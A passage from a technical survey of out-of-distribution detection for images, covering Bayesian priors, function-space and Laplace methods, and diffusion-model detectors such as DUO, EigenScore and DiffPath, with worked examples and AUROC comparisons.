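These are large gains for a method without reference data, and the last row shows some ability to detect near-OOD images. However, the baseline on SVHN is unusually low. Raw likelihood reached 0.982 on the same pair with Xiao and colleagues' VAE, but only 0.574 for Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, who say that it worked decently in the opposite direction, with CIFAR-10 as the training data. They report no results for that direction, so the experiments don't show whether a Bayesian VAE corrects the best-known likelihood reversal.

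They also applied the score to hidden codes, averaging the disagreement over the images that a code might produce. This could help systems that search a VAE's code space for new designs, such as molecules, and need to avoid codes that decode to nonsense. The score easily beat two simpler ones. But the test had no true labels, so they used the disagreement among five classifiers to label half of the codes OOD. This may favour a score that also measures disagreement.

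### Uncertainty away from the data depends on the prior

Bayesian inference does not require plausible models to disagree on inputs unlike the training data. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) shows this with a model that allows only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. Enough data from a small region can rule out $h$. Even with exact inference, the uncertainty then disappears everywhere, including at inputs nothing like the data.

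The same principle holds for neural networks, which allow many more functions. The training data determine the function near the training inputs, and the prior over functions governs how it may vary elsewhere. This prior follows from the architecture and the prior over the parameters. D'Angelo and Henning study networks that predict an output from an input, but a generative model's log-likelihood is also a function of its input, so the same question arises for generative models.

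They use Gaussian processes because these allow exact calculations. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint bell curve. A kernel, $k(x, x')$, gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. After a single measurement at $x_1$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the remaining variance at another input $x_*$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x_*)] = k(x_*, x_*) - \frac{k(x_*, x_1)^2}{k(x_1, x_1) + \sigma^2}$$

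The measured value doesn't appear in this formula, only the kernel and the location of the measurement.

For example, take a measurement at 0 with noise variance 0.01. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\frac{1}{2}(x-x')^2)$, makes nearby values similar and distant ones nearly independent. A periodic kernel, $\exp(-2\sin^2(\pi(x-x')/3))$, describes functions that repeat every 3 units. Both give every input a standard deviation of 1 before the measurement. Afterwards, the standard deviations are:

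| Input | RBF kernel | Periodic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Uncertainty rises with distance from the data under the RBF kernel, as out-of-distribution detection requires, but with the periodic kernel the model is as certain at 3 as at the measured point. This certainty is justified if the function repeats, but it makes the uncertainty useless for deciding whether an input resembles the training data.

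D'Angelo and Henning conclude that good prediction and good OOD detection can conflict. On periodic data, a periodic kernel had a lower mean squared test error than an RBF kernel (0.014 versus 0.029), but only the RBF kernel's uncertainty reflected where the training data lay.

They explain the RBF kernel's success by writing its posterior variance as a constant minus a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training inputs. This sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which estimates a density by placing a bump on every training point. The uncertainty is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the data. Even in this favourable case, a detector based on the uncertainty amounts to a density threshold, with the constant reference distribution that Bishop assumed. They also warn that kernel density estimates get much worse as the dimension grows.

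Ordinary networks don't have this kernel. As its layers become infinitely wide, a Bayesian network with suitable priors becomes a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function. For the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, the prior variance isn't constant and the kernel doesn't behave like a measure of distance. With one hidden layer, the prior variance rises with the average squared pixel value. If 0 stands for black, an all-black image has the lowest prior variance, and in this regression setting training can only lower it further. Raw likelihood is also misleading for largely black images.

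Some networks, such as those with cosine activations, can imitate the RBF kernel. D'Angelo and Henning sampled the posteriors of networks of moderate width and found uncertainties that resembled the infinite-width results, so the problem isn't just an artefact of infinite width. All of these experiments used two-dimensional data. They also trained an infinitely wide ReLU network on pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images per pair. The most uncertain digit from the test set had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain Fashion-MNIST image. Comparing these two extremes shows an overlap, but not how well the score works on average.

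### Holding the posterior to the prior at context points

If the prior over functions controls uncertainty away from the data, one remedy is to choose that prior directly. Ordinary variational inference looks for an approximate posterior $q$ over the parameters $\theta$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\right] - D_{KL}\left(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\right)$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the data $\mathcal{D}$, and the second penalizes distance from the prior over parameters. Function-space variational inference keeps the first term and changes the second:

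$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid f)\right] - D_{KL}\left(q(f_C)\,\|\,p(f_C)\right)$$

Here $f_C$ lists the function's values at a set of inputs $C$, called the context points. These points can come from the training set, from noise or from another dataset, and they need no labels. Reference data enter the method through $C$.

Suppose the prior at one context point has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the approximate posterior there has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. If both are bell curves, the penalty is

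$$\frac{1}{2}\left(s^2 + m^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\right)$$

The KL divergence between the posterior and the prior is zero when the two are equal. With a standard normal prior, it is 1.81 for a posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Training penalizes this divergence, which discourages the model from becoming certain at a context point unless the data justify it.

*Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proved that the divergence between two distributions over functions is the supremum of the divergences over all finite sets of inputs. Checking every set is impossible, so training uses a limited number of points. For neural networks, even the divergence at these points is hard to calculate. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, 2022) approximates the network as a linear function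 of its parameters. Its values at the context points then follow a joint Gaussian distribution, for which the divergence has a formula.

A small regression problem shows what context points can do and where their influence ends. Let the model consist of three heights, at $x = 0$, 3 and 6, joined by straight lines. The prior treats the heights as independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. There is one measurement, a value of 2 at $x = 0$ with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and the context points are 0 and 3. The objective then treats the three heights differently:

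- **At 0**, the fit and the penalty balance at a mean of 1.98 and a standard deviation of 0.10.
- **At 3**, there are no data, so the penalty keeps the height at its prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- **At 6**, neither term applies. A posterior that fixes this height at exactly 0 does as well as one that leaves it uncertain.

The model is properly uncertain at 3 but may be completely certain at 6, where there is just as little data. Ordinary variational inference would have kept the third height at its prior, because its penalty covers every parameter. That works here because each parameter controls one location. In a neural network, each parameter affects the output at many inputs, and a simple prior over parameters can imply an unsuitable prior over functions.

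A third context point at 6 would solve the problem in this example, but nobody can cover the space of images this way. D'Angelo and Henning describe choosing the set of points as difficult in practice and conceptually related to training on OOD data. They give a similar example of a prior over network weights that imitates a chosen Gaussian process but was matched to it only within a specified range of inputs.

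For a classifier, context points are similar to outlier exposure. If the prior favours no class, both methods discourage confident predictions on the reference images, but context points also encourage the models in the posterior to disagree on those images. Choosing the reference dataset therefore raises the same problems for both methods, including overlap with the test data.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples showing that reference images can have a narrow benefit, though both involve ordinary classifiers. In one, a network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an additional "unseen" class. It assigned bottles and cans to the unseen class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In the other, outlier exposure with TIN-597 improved a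 CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most datasets with new classes, but not of MNIST. Outlier exposure also lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered images of the known classes. An overly broad context set could plausibly do similar harm by making the model uncertain about unusual images it should classify.

### Reference data in a Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation builds an approximate posterior from a trained network. It places a Gaussian over the parameters, centred on their trained values, and sets the covariance to the inverse of the loss function's curvature. If a small change to a parameter sharply raises the loss, the curvature is high and the parameter has little uncertainty. The distribution of a parameter that hardly affects the training loss stays close to its prior. To save computation, researchers often apply the method only to the last layer.

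Reference data can raise or lower this uncertainty. Suppose a model $f(x) = w\,\phi(x)$ has one weight $w$ and a fixed feature $\phi$, and the prior variance and noise variance are both 1. If 99 training inputs all have $\phi = 1$, the variance of the weight is $1/(1+99) = 0.01$. The model's output for a foreign input with $\phi = 1$ has the same variance. Adding 900 such foreign inputs to the curvature calculation would lower the variance to 0.001, which would reduce the model's uncertainty on the inputs it should flag.

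Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, observed this effect in a text classifier trained on newsgroup posts. To study uncertainty estimation without the original training data, they calculated the curvature from posts in one subject area at a time. Uncertainty fell most in the area used for the calculation. With computing posts, it was 0.28 times the level expected from the full data on computing and 1.88 times that level on the discussion groups, after removing differences in overall scale. Assuming equal uncertainty for every parameter, which needs no data, preserved the ranking of inputs better than using any single subject area did.

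To raise uncertainty on reference data, the model needs a feature that is nonzero on those data but not on the training data. In the example, we can add a second feature $\psi$ that is 0 on every training input and 1 on the reference inputs. Setting its weight to 0 leaves every prediction unchanged. But the training data give no information about this weight, so its variance stays at 1, and the output variance on a reference input rises from 0.01 to 1.01.

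*Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2021) applies this idea to neural networks by adding hidden units that alter the curvature but leave the network's predictions unchanged. These units are trained to raise uncertainty on OOD data while keeping it low on in-distribution data. This avoids a drawback of outlier exposure, which changes the predictions themselves. Coverage remains a problem, since a unit that responds to one kind of OOD image may stay inactive on another.

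### More training data, less epistemic uncertainty

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach because, they argue, epistemic uncertainty can't define an OOD input. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to settle on one model. With unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior would collapse to a single model and the uncertainty would disappear, but OOD inputs would still exist.

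They illustrate this with a last-layer Laplace approximation for a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, built on features from a network trained on ImageNet. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a network with a single parameter setting.

The argument is right about the amount of uncertainty, but a detector's AUROC depends only on how it ranks the inputs. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean. After $n$ observations that average 0, with a flat prior, the mean has a posterior standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The log-densities that models from this posterior give to an input $x$ have the variance

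$$\frac{x^2}{n} + \frac{1}{2n^2}$$

At $x = 3$, this variance is 0.905 after 10 observations and 0.009 after 1,000. The average log-density stays close to −5.4, so WAIC approaches the raw likelihood as $n$ grows. But the variance increases with distance from 0 for every $n$, so a detector that uses only the variance ranks inputs in the same order after 1,000 observations as after 10. Li and colleagues show the highest class probability after averaging over the posterior. Like WAIC, this score combines disagreement with another quantity, and the contribution from disagreement can vanish.

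Whether the uncertainty vanishes at all also depends on the model. In the Gaussian process with the RBF kernel, a million repeated measurements at x = 0 would leave the standard deviation at x = 3 almost exactly equal to 1. A linear last layer can lose its uncertainty everywhere, because enough data from any region can determine its weights. Li and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence about last-layer methods but weaker evidence about posteriors over more flexible functions.

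They also give a simple example of a worse model making a better detector, as Zhang and colleagues found with Glow. The in-distribution data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the OOD data one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A posterior with enough data settles on the correct mean of 0, and a threshold on its density gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model whose mean is very far to the left would reach 0.921, because it ranks inputs from left to right, as the likelihood ratio does.

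### Small training sets

The objection suggests that Bayesian methods should be most useful when training data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested this with at most 5,000 training images. They drew 500 models from each approximate posterior and compared two scores. Predictive entropy measures how evenly the averaged prediction is spread over the classes. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, so it measures only their disagreement. If two models each give "cat" and "dog" equal probability, the predictive entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0. If one is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", both scores are 1 bit.

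The table gives AUROC values for classifiers trained on MNIST, with Fashion-MNIST as the OOD data.

| Training images | Ordinary network, entropy | Bayesian network, entropy | Bayesian network, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.524 | 0.831 | 0.816 |
| 1,000 | 0.680 | 0.846 | 0.840 |
| 5,000 | 0.793 | 0.942 | 0.938 |

The Bayesian advantage in entropy fell from 0.31 to 0.15 as the training set grew tenfold, which fits the objection. But the Bayesian scores improved with more data. With the smallest training set, the Bayesian network was also much more accurate (92.6% against 84.2%), so some of its better detection may reflect a better classifier. At 5,000 images, the accuracies were nearly equal (97.9% and 97.0%), but a clear gain in detection remained.

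On CIFAR-10 with 5,000 training images, little of the advantage remained. Averaged over four OOD datasets, entropy scored 0.912 for the Bayesian network and 0.905 for the ordinary one. Mutual information reached only 0.687. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the prior, which was a single bell curve for each parameter rather than the more flexible mixture of two they had used for MNIST. This explanation agrees with D'Angelo and Henning's argument, but it remains untested because the two experiments also used different architectures and training methods.

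The CIFAR-10 networks also used reference data. Both started from parameters trained on ImageNet, and the Bayesian network's prior was built from the same parameters. Starting from these parameters may partly explain why the ordinary network did so well with only 5,000 images of its own.

### Generative uncertainty in diffusion models

*Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Jazbec, Wong-Toi et al., 2025) also applies the Laplace approximation to large diffusion models, but uses it to find poor images among those a model has generated. The method applies the approximation to the last layer of a trained network and draws five parameter settings from the resulting posterior. Each setting is then used to generate an image from the same random noise. If the images differ greatly, the uncertainty for that noise is high.

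Comparing the images pixel by pixel was uninformative, because two images can look nearly identical and still differ at many pixels. Jazbec and colleagues therefore compare embeddings from CLIP, a pretrained image encoder. The posterior uses no reference data, but the score depends on what CLIP learned from its training images. In tests, Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 images and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. This filter worked much better than earlier uncertainty-based filters.

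The method can't yet detect out-of-distribution inputs. It assigns uncertainty to the noise from which generation starts, so scoring an existing photograph would first require finding noise that generates it.

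## Diffusion models and the data they are trained and calibrated on

A diffusion model can also score existing images. It has learned to remove noise only from its training images, so we might expect it to do worse on images of other kinds. A reconstruction detector therefore adds noise to an image, has the model restore it, and measures how far the result is from the original.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* includes two detectors of this type, DDPM-OOD and LMD, in its comparisons. DDPM-OOD adds noise to an image, restores it and measures how similar the result looks to the original. LMD masks part of the image and has the model fill in the gap. Both need many restoration steps. DDPM-OOD takes 350 passes through the network per image and LMD takes 10,000. Javid and colleagues timed them at 3.6 and 191 seconds per image on one A100 graphics processor.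 DDPM-OOD measures similarity using features from a deep network trained on other photographs, so it still depends on some reference data.

### When foreign images are easier to restore

The simplest reconstruction score is the squared difference between the original image $x$ and the restored one. Javid and colleagues, who developed the detector DUO, show how this score can reverse. Let $x_t$ be the noisy image, and let $D_p$ and $D_q$ be the best possible denoisers for the in-distribution source $p$ and the OOD source $q$. Given $x_t$, each denoiser returns the average of the clean images from its source that could have produced $x_t$, weighted by their probability.

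For an OOD image, the error of the in-distribution denoiser has two parts:

$$x - D_p(x_t) = \left(x - D_q(x_t)\right) + \left(D_q(x_t) - D_p(x_t)\right)$$

Squaring the right side produces a cross term, but this averages to zero because $D_q(x_t)$ is the mean of the clean OOD images behind $x_t$. Subtracting the average error on in-distribution images then gives the gap between the two datasets:

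$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\|x-D_q(x_t)\|^2-\mathbb{E}_p\|x-D_p(x_t)\|^2}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\|D_q(x_t)-D_p(x_t)\|^2}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

The mismatch is never negative. The difference in difficulty compares how well each dataset's own best denoiser can denoise it, and is negative if the OOD images are easier to denoise. If they are easy enough, this difference outweighs the mismatch and the OOD images get the lower error.

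The two bell curves used earlier to compare density with the density ratio are also an example of this. The in-distribution data have a standard deviation of 1 and the OOD data 0.1, both with mean 0. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best in-distribution denoiser halves the noisy value. Its average squared error is 0.50 on in-distribution data and 0.25 on OOD data. The best OOD denoiser would have an error of 0.01 on OOD data, so the difference in difficulty is −0.49 (0.01 − 0.50) and the mismatch is 0.24 (0.25 − 0.01).

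Javid and colleagues find that, for Gaussian distributions with the same mean in any number of dimensions, the gap in reconstruction error depends only on the difference between the covariance matrices. The gap is negative whenever the OOD data have less variance in some directions and no more in any other. Nalisnick and colleagues' formula for the likelihood of constant-volume flows has the same structure, so reconstruction error shares the likelihood's bias towards datasets with low variance.

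Javid and colleagues checked the explanation with networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. House numbers were much easier to denoise than photographs, even when each dataset had its own network, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of this advantage. With SVHN as the OOD dataset, reconstruction error alone had an AUROC of 0.148 when CIFAR-10 was in-distribution and 0.122 when CIFAR-100 was. With SVHN in-distribution and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the AUROC was 0.993. Raw likelihood shows the same one-way reversal.

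Shoushtari and colleagues had argued that OOD images always have the larger error on average, but this does not follow from the inequality they start from. That inequality correctly states that $D_p$ can do no better than $D_q$ on the same OOD images. A detector instead compares one denoiser's errors on two sets of images, and those errors also depend on how hard each set is to denoise.

### Uncertainty between two groups of images

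Javid and colleagues also describe a case where the reconstruction error reverses but another property of the denoiser does not. The in-distribution data lie on two parallel sheets, and the OOD data lie on the plane halfway between them. Only the position across the sheets matters, so one number can represent each image. Let the in-distribution value be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the OOD value be 0. Given a noisy value $x_t$, where the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best denoiser returns $\tanh(x_t/\sigma^2)$.

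The variance of the clean value, given the noisy one, measures the denoiser's uncertainty. Here it equals $1-\tanh^2(x_t/\sigma^2)$. The averages are:

| Noise σ | Error, in-distribution | Error, OOD | Uncertainty, in-distribution | Uncertainty, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

Heavy noise hides which sheet a value came from, so the denoiser usually returns something close to 0, which is nearly correct for OOD values and wrong for all the others. With light noise, the denoiser can usually identify the sheet, and its errors are larger for OOD values, as expected. The uncertainty is higher for OOD values at both noise levels, because it is highest near 0, where noisy OOD values are most common. Javid and colleagues prove that the uncertainty is higher for OOD values at every noise level in the two-sheet model, though the difference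 becomes tiny when the noise is heavy.

The example was built to favour uncertainty. With the single bell curve above, the uncertainty is 0.50 for every input, so it can't distinguish one input from another.

Shoushtari and colleagues' EigenScore uses this uncertainty as its score. For an image, the uncertainty is a covariance matrix over all pixel values. By an identity from statistics, this matrix equals $\sigma^2$ times the derivative of the denoiser, so EigenScore can estimate it by changing the noisy image slightly and observing how the restored image changes. It repeats this to find the few directions with the most uncertainty and adds up their variances. It then standardizes the totals at several noise levels using statistics from the in-distribution training set. In Shoushtari and colleagues' tests on twelve pairs of datasets, EigenScore had an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with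 0.652 for squared reconstruction error.

The estimate takes about 7,000 passes through the network, or 9.5 seconds, per image. EigenScore's published average is higher, at 0.869, after Shoushtari and colleagues tuned the noise levels and the averaging on a validation set. Most of the gain comes from CIFAR-100 against CelebA, which rose from 0.448 to 0.700.

### One diffusion model for many in-distribution datasets

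The detectors above need a new diffusion model for each in-distribution dataset. Heng and colleagues proposed DiffPath, which uses one model for all of them. They tried two models, one they had trained on CelebA and an existing one trained on ImageNet.

DiffPath follows the probability-flow equation from the image to noise in ten steps. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the image, which determines how the image moves next. The size of this estimate measures the speed of the path, and its change between steps measures the curvature. Heng and colleagues found that even images unlike the training data end up close to pure noise, but that images from different datasets take different paths.

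Their theory relates the difference between two datasets to the difference between their paths, but it doesn't predict which dataset will have the faster or more curved path. Heng and colleagues therefore compute the path statistics of the in-distribution training images, fit a simple density model to those statistics, and score a new image by the density the model assigns to its statistics. DiffPath trains the large network on reference data and only the small density model on in-distribution data, which reverses the usual arrangement.

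The total curvature alone could not separate CIFAR-10 from its own negatives (AUROC 0.500), because a photograph and its negative have paths that mirror each other and therefore have the same curvature. The main version uses six numbers, which are the sums of the first, second and third powers of the network's outputs and of their changes between steps. The odd powers preserve the signs, and the AUROC rose to 0.994.

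The choice of training set made a large difference on some pairs. In the table, the dataset before "vs" is in-distribution. The mean covers twelve pairs, including some with the Textures dataset.

| Network trained on | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.939 | 0.484 | 0.719 | 0.604 | 0.853 |
| SVHN | 0.742 | 0.482 | 0.706 | 0.579 | 0.838 |
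| CelebA | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.998 | 0.590 | 0.931 |
| ImageNet | 0.856 | 0.502 | 0.807 | 0.580 | 0.850 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.338 | 0.426 | 0.577 | 0.538 | 0.501 |

CelebA's wide lead as a training set comes from the six of the twelve pairs that include CelebA itself. On the other six, the means are 0.888 for the network trained on CIFAR-10, 0.883 for CelebA, 0.861 for SVHN and 0.857 for ImageNet. Heng and colleagues conclude that DiffPath benefits from training on the in-distribution data but doesn't require it. Training on the OOD data can also help. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, only the network trained on CelebA, the OOD dataset, did better than guessing. A user who doesn't know what OOD images to expect can't count on this advantage.

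The experiments also showed that resizing images can inflate the AUROC. The ImageNet network takes images of 64 × 64 pixels, so CIFAR-10 photographs have to be enlarged, which blurs them, while CelebA photographs have to be reduced. With this simple resizing, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999, because the network was separating blurred images from sharp ones. When Heng and colleagues reduced the faces to 32 × 32 pixels before enlarging both datasets in the same way, the AUROC fell to 0.502.

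Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models*, also use one pretrained diffusion model for several datasets. As the network removes noise, it estimates the score, the direction in which the log-density rises fastest, and they look at the errors in this estimate. They also found that a model trained on CelebA worked better than one trained on ImageNet in several settings. This runs against the idea that a reference model should learn from the most varied collection available. Variety matters when the model has to assign likelihoods to many kinds of image, but these methods only need paths that differ between datasets.

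Path statistics have also helped with data other than photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues, 2025) tests a diffusion model on proteins bound to small molecules. The model's likelihood misclassified one unfamiliar but simple group of proteins as in-distribution, and adding eighteen path statistics corrected the error.

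### Sensitivity inside the network

DUO combines the reconstruction error with the sensitivity of an intermediate layer, meaning how strongly its outputs react to small changes in the noisy image. Unlike DiffPath, it needs a diffusion model trained on the in-distribution data. The sensitivity score has four steps:

1. Add noise to the image and choose 32 random directions in pixel space.
2. Move the noisy image a short distance forwards and backwards along each direction, and record how the layer's outputs change.
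3. Find the main patterns in the 32 recorded changes and add up the strength of the three strongest (the largest eigenvalues).
4. Repeat this at three noise levels and average the results, giving more weight to levels at which the score varies less among in-distribution images.

A layer's sensitivity can contain information that its outputs lack. In one of Javid and colleagues' examples, in-distribution inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and OOD inputs between 2 and 2.5. A feature returns $x$ for the in-distribution inputs and $2(x-2)$ for the OOD inputs, so its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both groups and can't separate them. But its slope is 1 for the in-distribution inputs and 2 for the OOD inputs, which separates them perfectly.

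They measure an intermediate layer because later layers can weaken or cancel this signal. In their tests with SVHN as the OOD data, sensitivity rose at intermediate layers but stayed about the same or fell at the network's output.

Both signals are then standardized to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on 500 in-distribution images. With $z_R$ for reconstruction and $z_J$ for sensitivity, the final score is

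$$S = \gamma\,z_R + (1-\gamma)\,z_J$$

Average AUROC over twelve dataset pairs was 0.704 for reconstruction alone, 0.856 for sensitivity alone and 0.897 for the combination. The network can process the 32 directions in parallel, so an image takes only 0.28 seconds.

### Rotated and flipped images as reference data

DUO users have to choose a layer and the weight $\gamma$. To do this without OOD images, Javid and colleagues make substitutes by rotating the 500 in-distribution images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and flipping them upside down. They select the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered images from the originals. The best layer's average AUROC on this task was 0.87 for CIFAR-10, 0.82 for CelebA, 0.73 for CIFAR-100 and 0.69 for SVHN.

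The same images determine the weight. Let $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_J$ be the average increases in the two signals on the altered images, in standard deviations, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the signals on the originals. If both signals are useful, the weight that best separates the averages is

$$\gamma = \frac{\Delta_R - \rho\,\Delta_J}{(1-\rho)(\Delta_R + \Delta_J)}$$

For CIFAR-10, the altered images raised sensitivity by 2.63 standard deviations and reconstruction error by 0.44, and the correlation was −0.10. The formula therefore gives reconstruction a weight of 0.21.

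The altered copies in DUO are reference data, although Javid and colleagues call the method fully unsupervised because it uses no OOD images. The copies stand in for the unknown OOD images, just as mutated clothing images did when Ren and colleagues tuned their likelihood ratio without real OOD data. They have less influence than negative examples because no network is trained on them and they are used only to choose one layer and one weight.

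With an ideal denoiser, rotated and flipped images also can't reveal that reconstruction error will reverse on simpler images. A rotated dataset is exactly as hard to denoise as the original, because an ideal denoiser could rotate each image back, restore it and rotate the result again. The difference in difficulty is therefore zero, leaving only the mismatch, which can't be negative.

For CIFAR-100, reconstruction error appeared slightly useful on the altered images, so it received a weight of 0.32. But reconstruction error is strongly reversed on SVHN, and including it lowered the AUROC there from 0.899 for sensitivity alone to 0.839. The combination does help in other cases, such as SVHN against CIFAR-10, where it raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.995.

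To see how much better real OOD images would be than rotated ones, Javid and colleagues also chose the layer and noise levels with images from one other dataset. They used CelebA for the CIFAR and SVHN models, and CIFAR-10 for the CelebA model. The average AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.920, which they take as evidence that better selection could still improve DUO. But all of the gain came from pairs whose OOD test images came from the dataset used to choose the settings, such as CIFAR-100 against CelebA, which rose from 0.544 to 0.769. On the eight other pairs, the average fell by 0.002, so real OOD images were no better than rotated ones for detecting other kinds of OOD data.

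The right alterations depend on the domain. When Javid and colleagues applied DUO to recorded movements of simulated robots, they used random noise, shuffled time steps and reversed time instead of rotations. Rotations would probably be less useful for microscope or satellite images, which often have no natural upright position.

Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, use similar transformations in a different way. They transform the noisy test image $x_t$ with an operation $g$, such as a flip, a rotation or a shift, and compute the network's score $s$. They then undo the transformation and compare the result with the score of the untransformed image:

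$$\left\|g^{-1}s(g\,x_t) - s(x_t)\right\|^2$$

A large difference marks the image as OOD. GEPC uses the transformations to compute its score and calibrates that score only on in-distribution images, so no transformed image serves as an example of OOD data. Rouzoumka and colleagues assume that in-distribution data look roughly the same after the transformations, whereas DUO's selection step needs transformed images to look unlike the in-distribution data. GEPC can also use a network trained on another dataset. In one test, Rouzoumka and colleagues applied a network trained on LSUN photographs to radar images.

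### The comparison on twelve pairs

Javid and colleagues compared DUO with earlier methods on every ordered pair of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. DiffPath used a network trained on CelebA for every pair. The table shows eight of the twelve pairs and the averages over all twelve.

| In-distribution | OOD | Likelihood | DDPM-OOD | DiffPath | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.545 | 0.944 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
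| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.618 | 0.554 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.599 | 0.642 | 0.885 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.480 | 0.462 | 0.475 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.481 | 0.870 | 0.724 | 0.661 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.887 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.636 | 0.996 | 0.328 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.753 | 0.992 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 1.000 |
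| Average of all twelve | | 0.584 | 0.817 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

GEPC also averaged 0.784, and Abdi and colleagues' method 0.810.

DUO and EigenScore make real progress on near-OOD data. Their AUROC of about 0.88 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is far above the 0.668 that Schirrmeister and colleagues got from two Glow models with Tiny Images as the reference, and neither method uses outside images. CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 is much harder, and DUO reaches only 0.657. The AUROCs for the two directions still add up to 1.53, well above the 1 expected of a detector that ignores its in-distribution data. The sum is 1.08 for DDPM-OOD and 1.03 for DiffPath. DUO's small lead over EigenScore on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 means little, because the standard error is about 0.017 with 500 test images from each dataset.

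DiffPath's results for CelebA show that the effect of a reference dataset can be hard to predict. DiffPath is the best method in the table for CIFAR-100 against CelebA, probably because its network was trained on faces. But for SVHN against CelebA, with the same training data, it ranks most faces as more typical than house numbers. Heng and colleagues reported 0.979 for that pair, also with a network trained on CelebA, but Javid and colleagues used a different type of diffusion model, so the training data alone don't determine the result. DiffPath's last step is also a density threshold, though in six dimensions instead of thousands, so it can still miss OOD images in regions of high density.

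The table's figures for older methods are less certain than they appear. The results for DDPM-OOD and DiffPath, like the likelihood figures, are identical to those Shoushtari and colleagues had published, and the two papers share an author. Heng and colleagues had found only 0.390 for DDPM-OOD on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The table also omits MSMA, which measures the network's score at several noise levels and was the best method in Heng and colleagues' comparison. On the nine pairs that both comparisons cover, MSMA averaged 0.928 in Heng and colleagues' tests, while EigenScore averaged 0.925 and DUO 0.969 in the later tests. DUO still has the highest average, but EigenScore may not have been its strongest competitor.

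Image resizing may also affect the later results. In a separate near-OOD test by Javid and colleagues, DiffPath had an AUROC of 0.993 for CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet but only 0.554 against CIFAR-100. Heng and colleagues had reported an average of 0.607 for the same two OOD datasets, using a network trained on ImageNet and more careful resizing. Tiny ImageNet images are 64 × 64 pixels and must be shrunk to match CIFAR-10, while CIFAR-100 images are already the right size. DiffPath may therefore be detecting traces of the resizing, although the different training data could also explain part of the gap between the two studies.

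## When a reference distribution separates the two kinds of input

Zhang and Wischik argue that most of these methods are the same test in different forms. Each one compares the in-distribution density with a second density that stands in for the unknown OOD source, and the methods differ in how they build the stand-in:

- **Raw likelihood** uses a constant.
- **Mutated copies** use a model of damaged training images.
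- **A local model** uses the training images, but sees only small patches of them.
- **A compressor** uses a density proportional to $2^{-B}$, where $B$ is the file length in bits.
- **A general image collection** supplies either a second generative model or the second class of a classifier.
- **Label entropy**, a score for classifiers that flags inputs with evenly spread class probabilities, uses the in-distribution density multiplied by $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of those probabilities.

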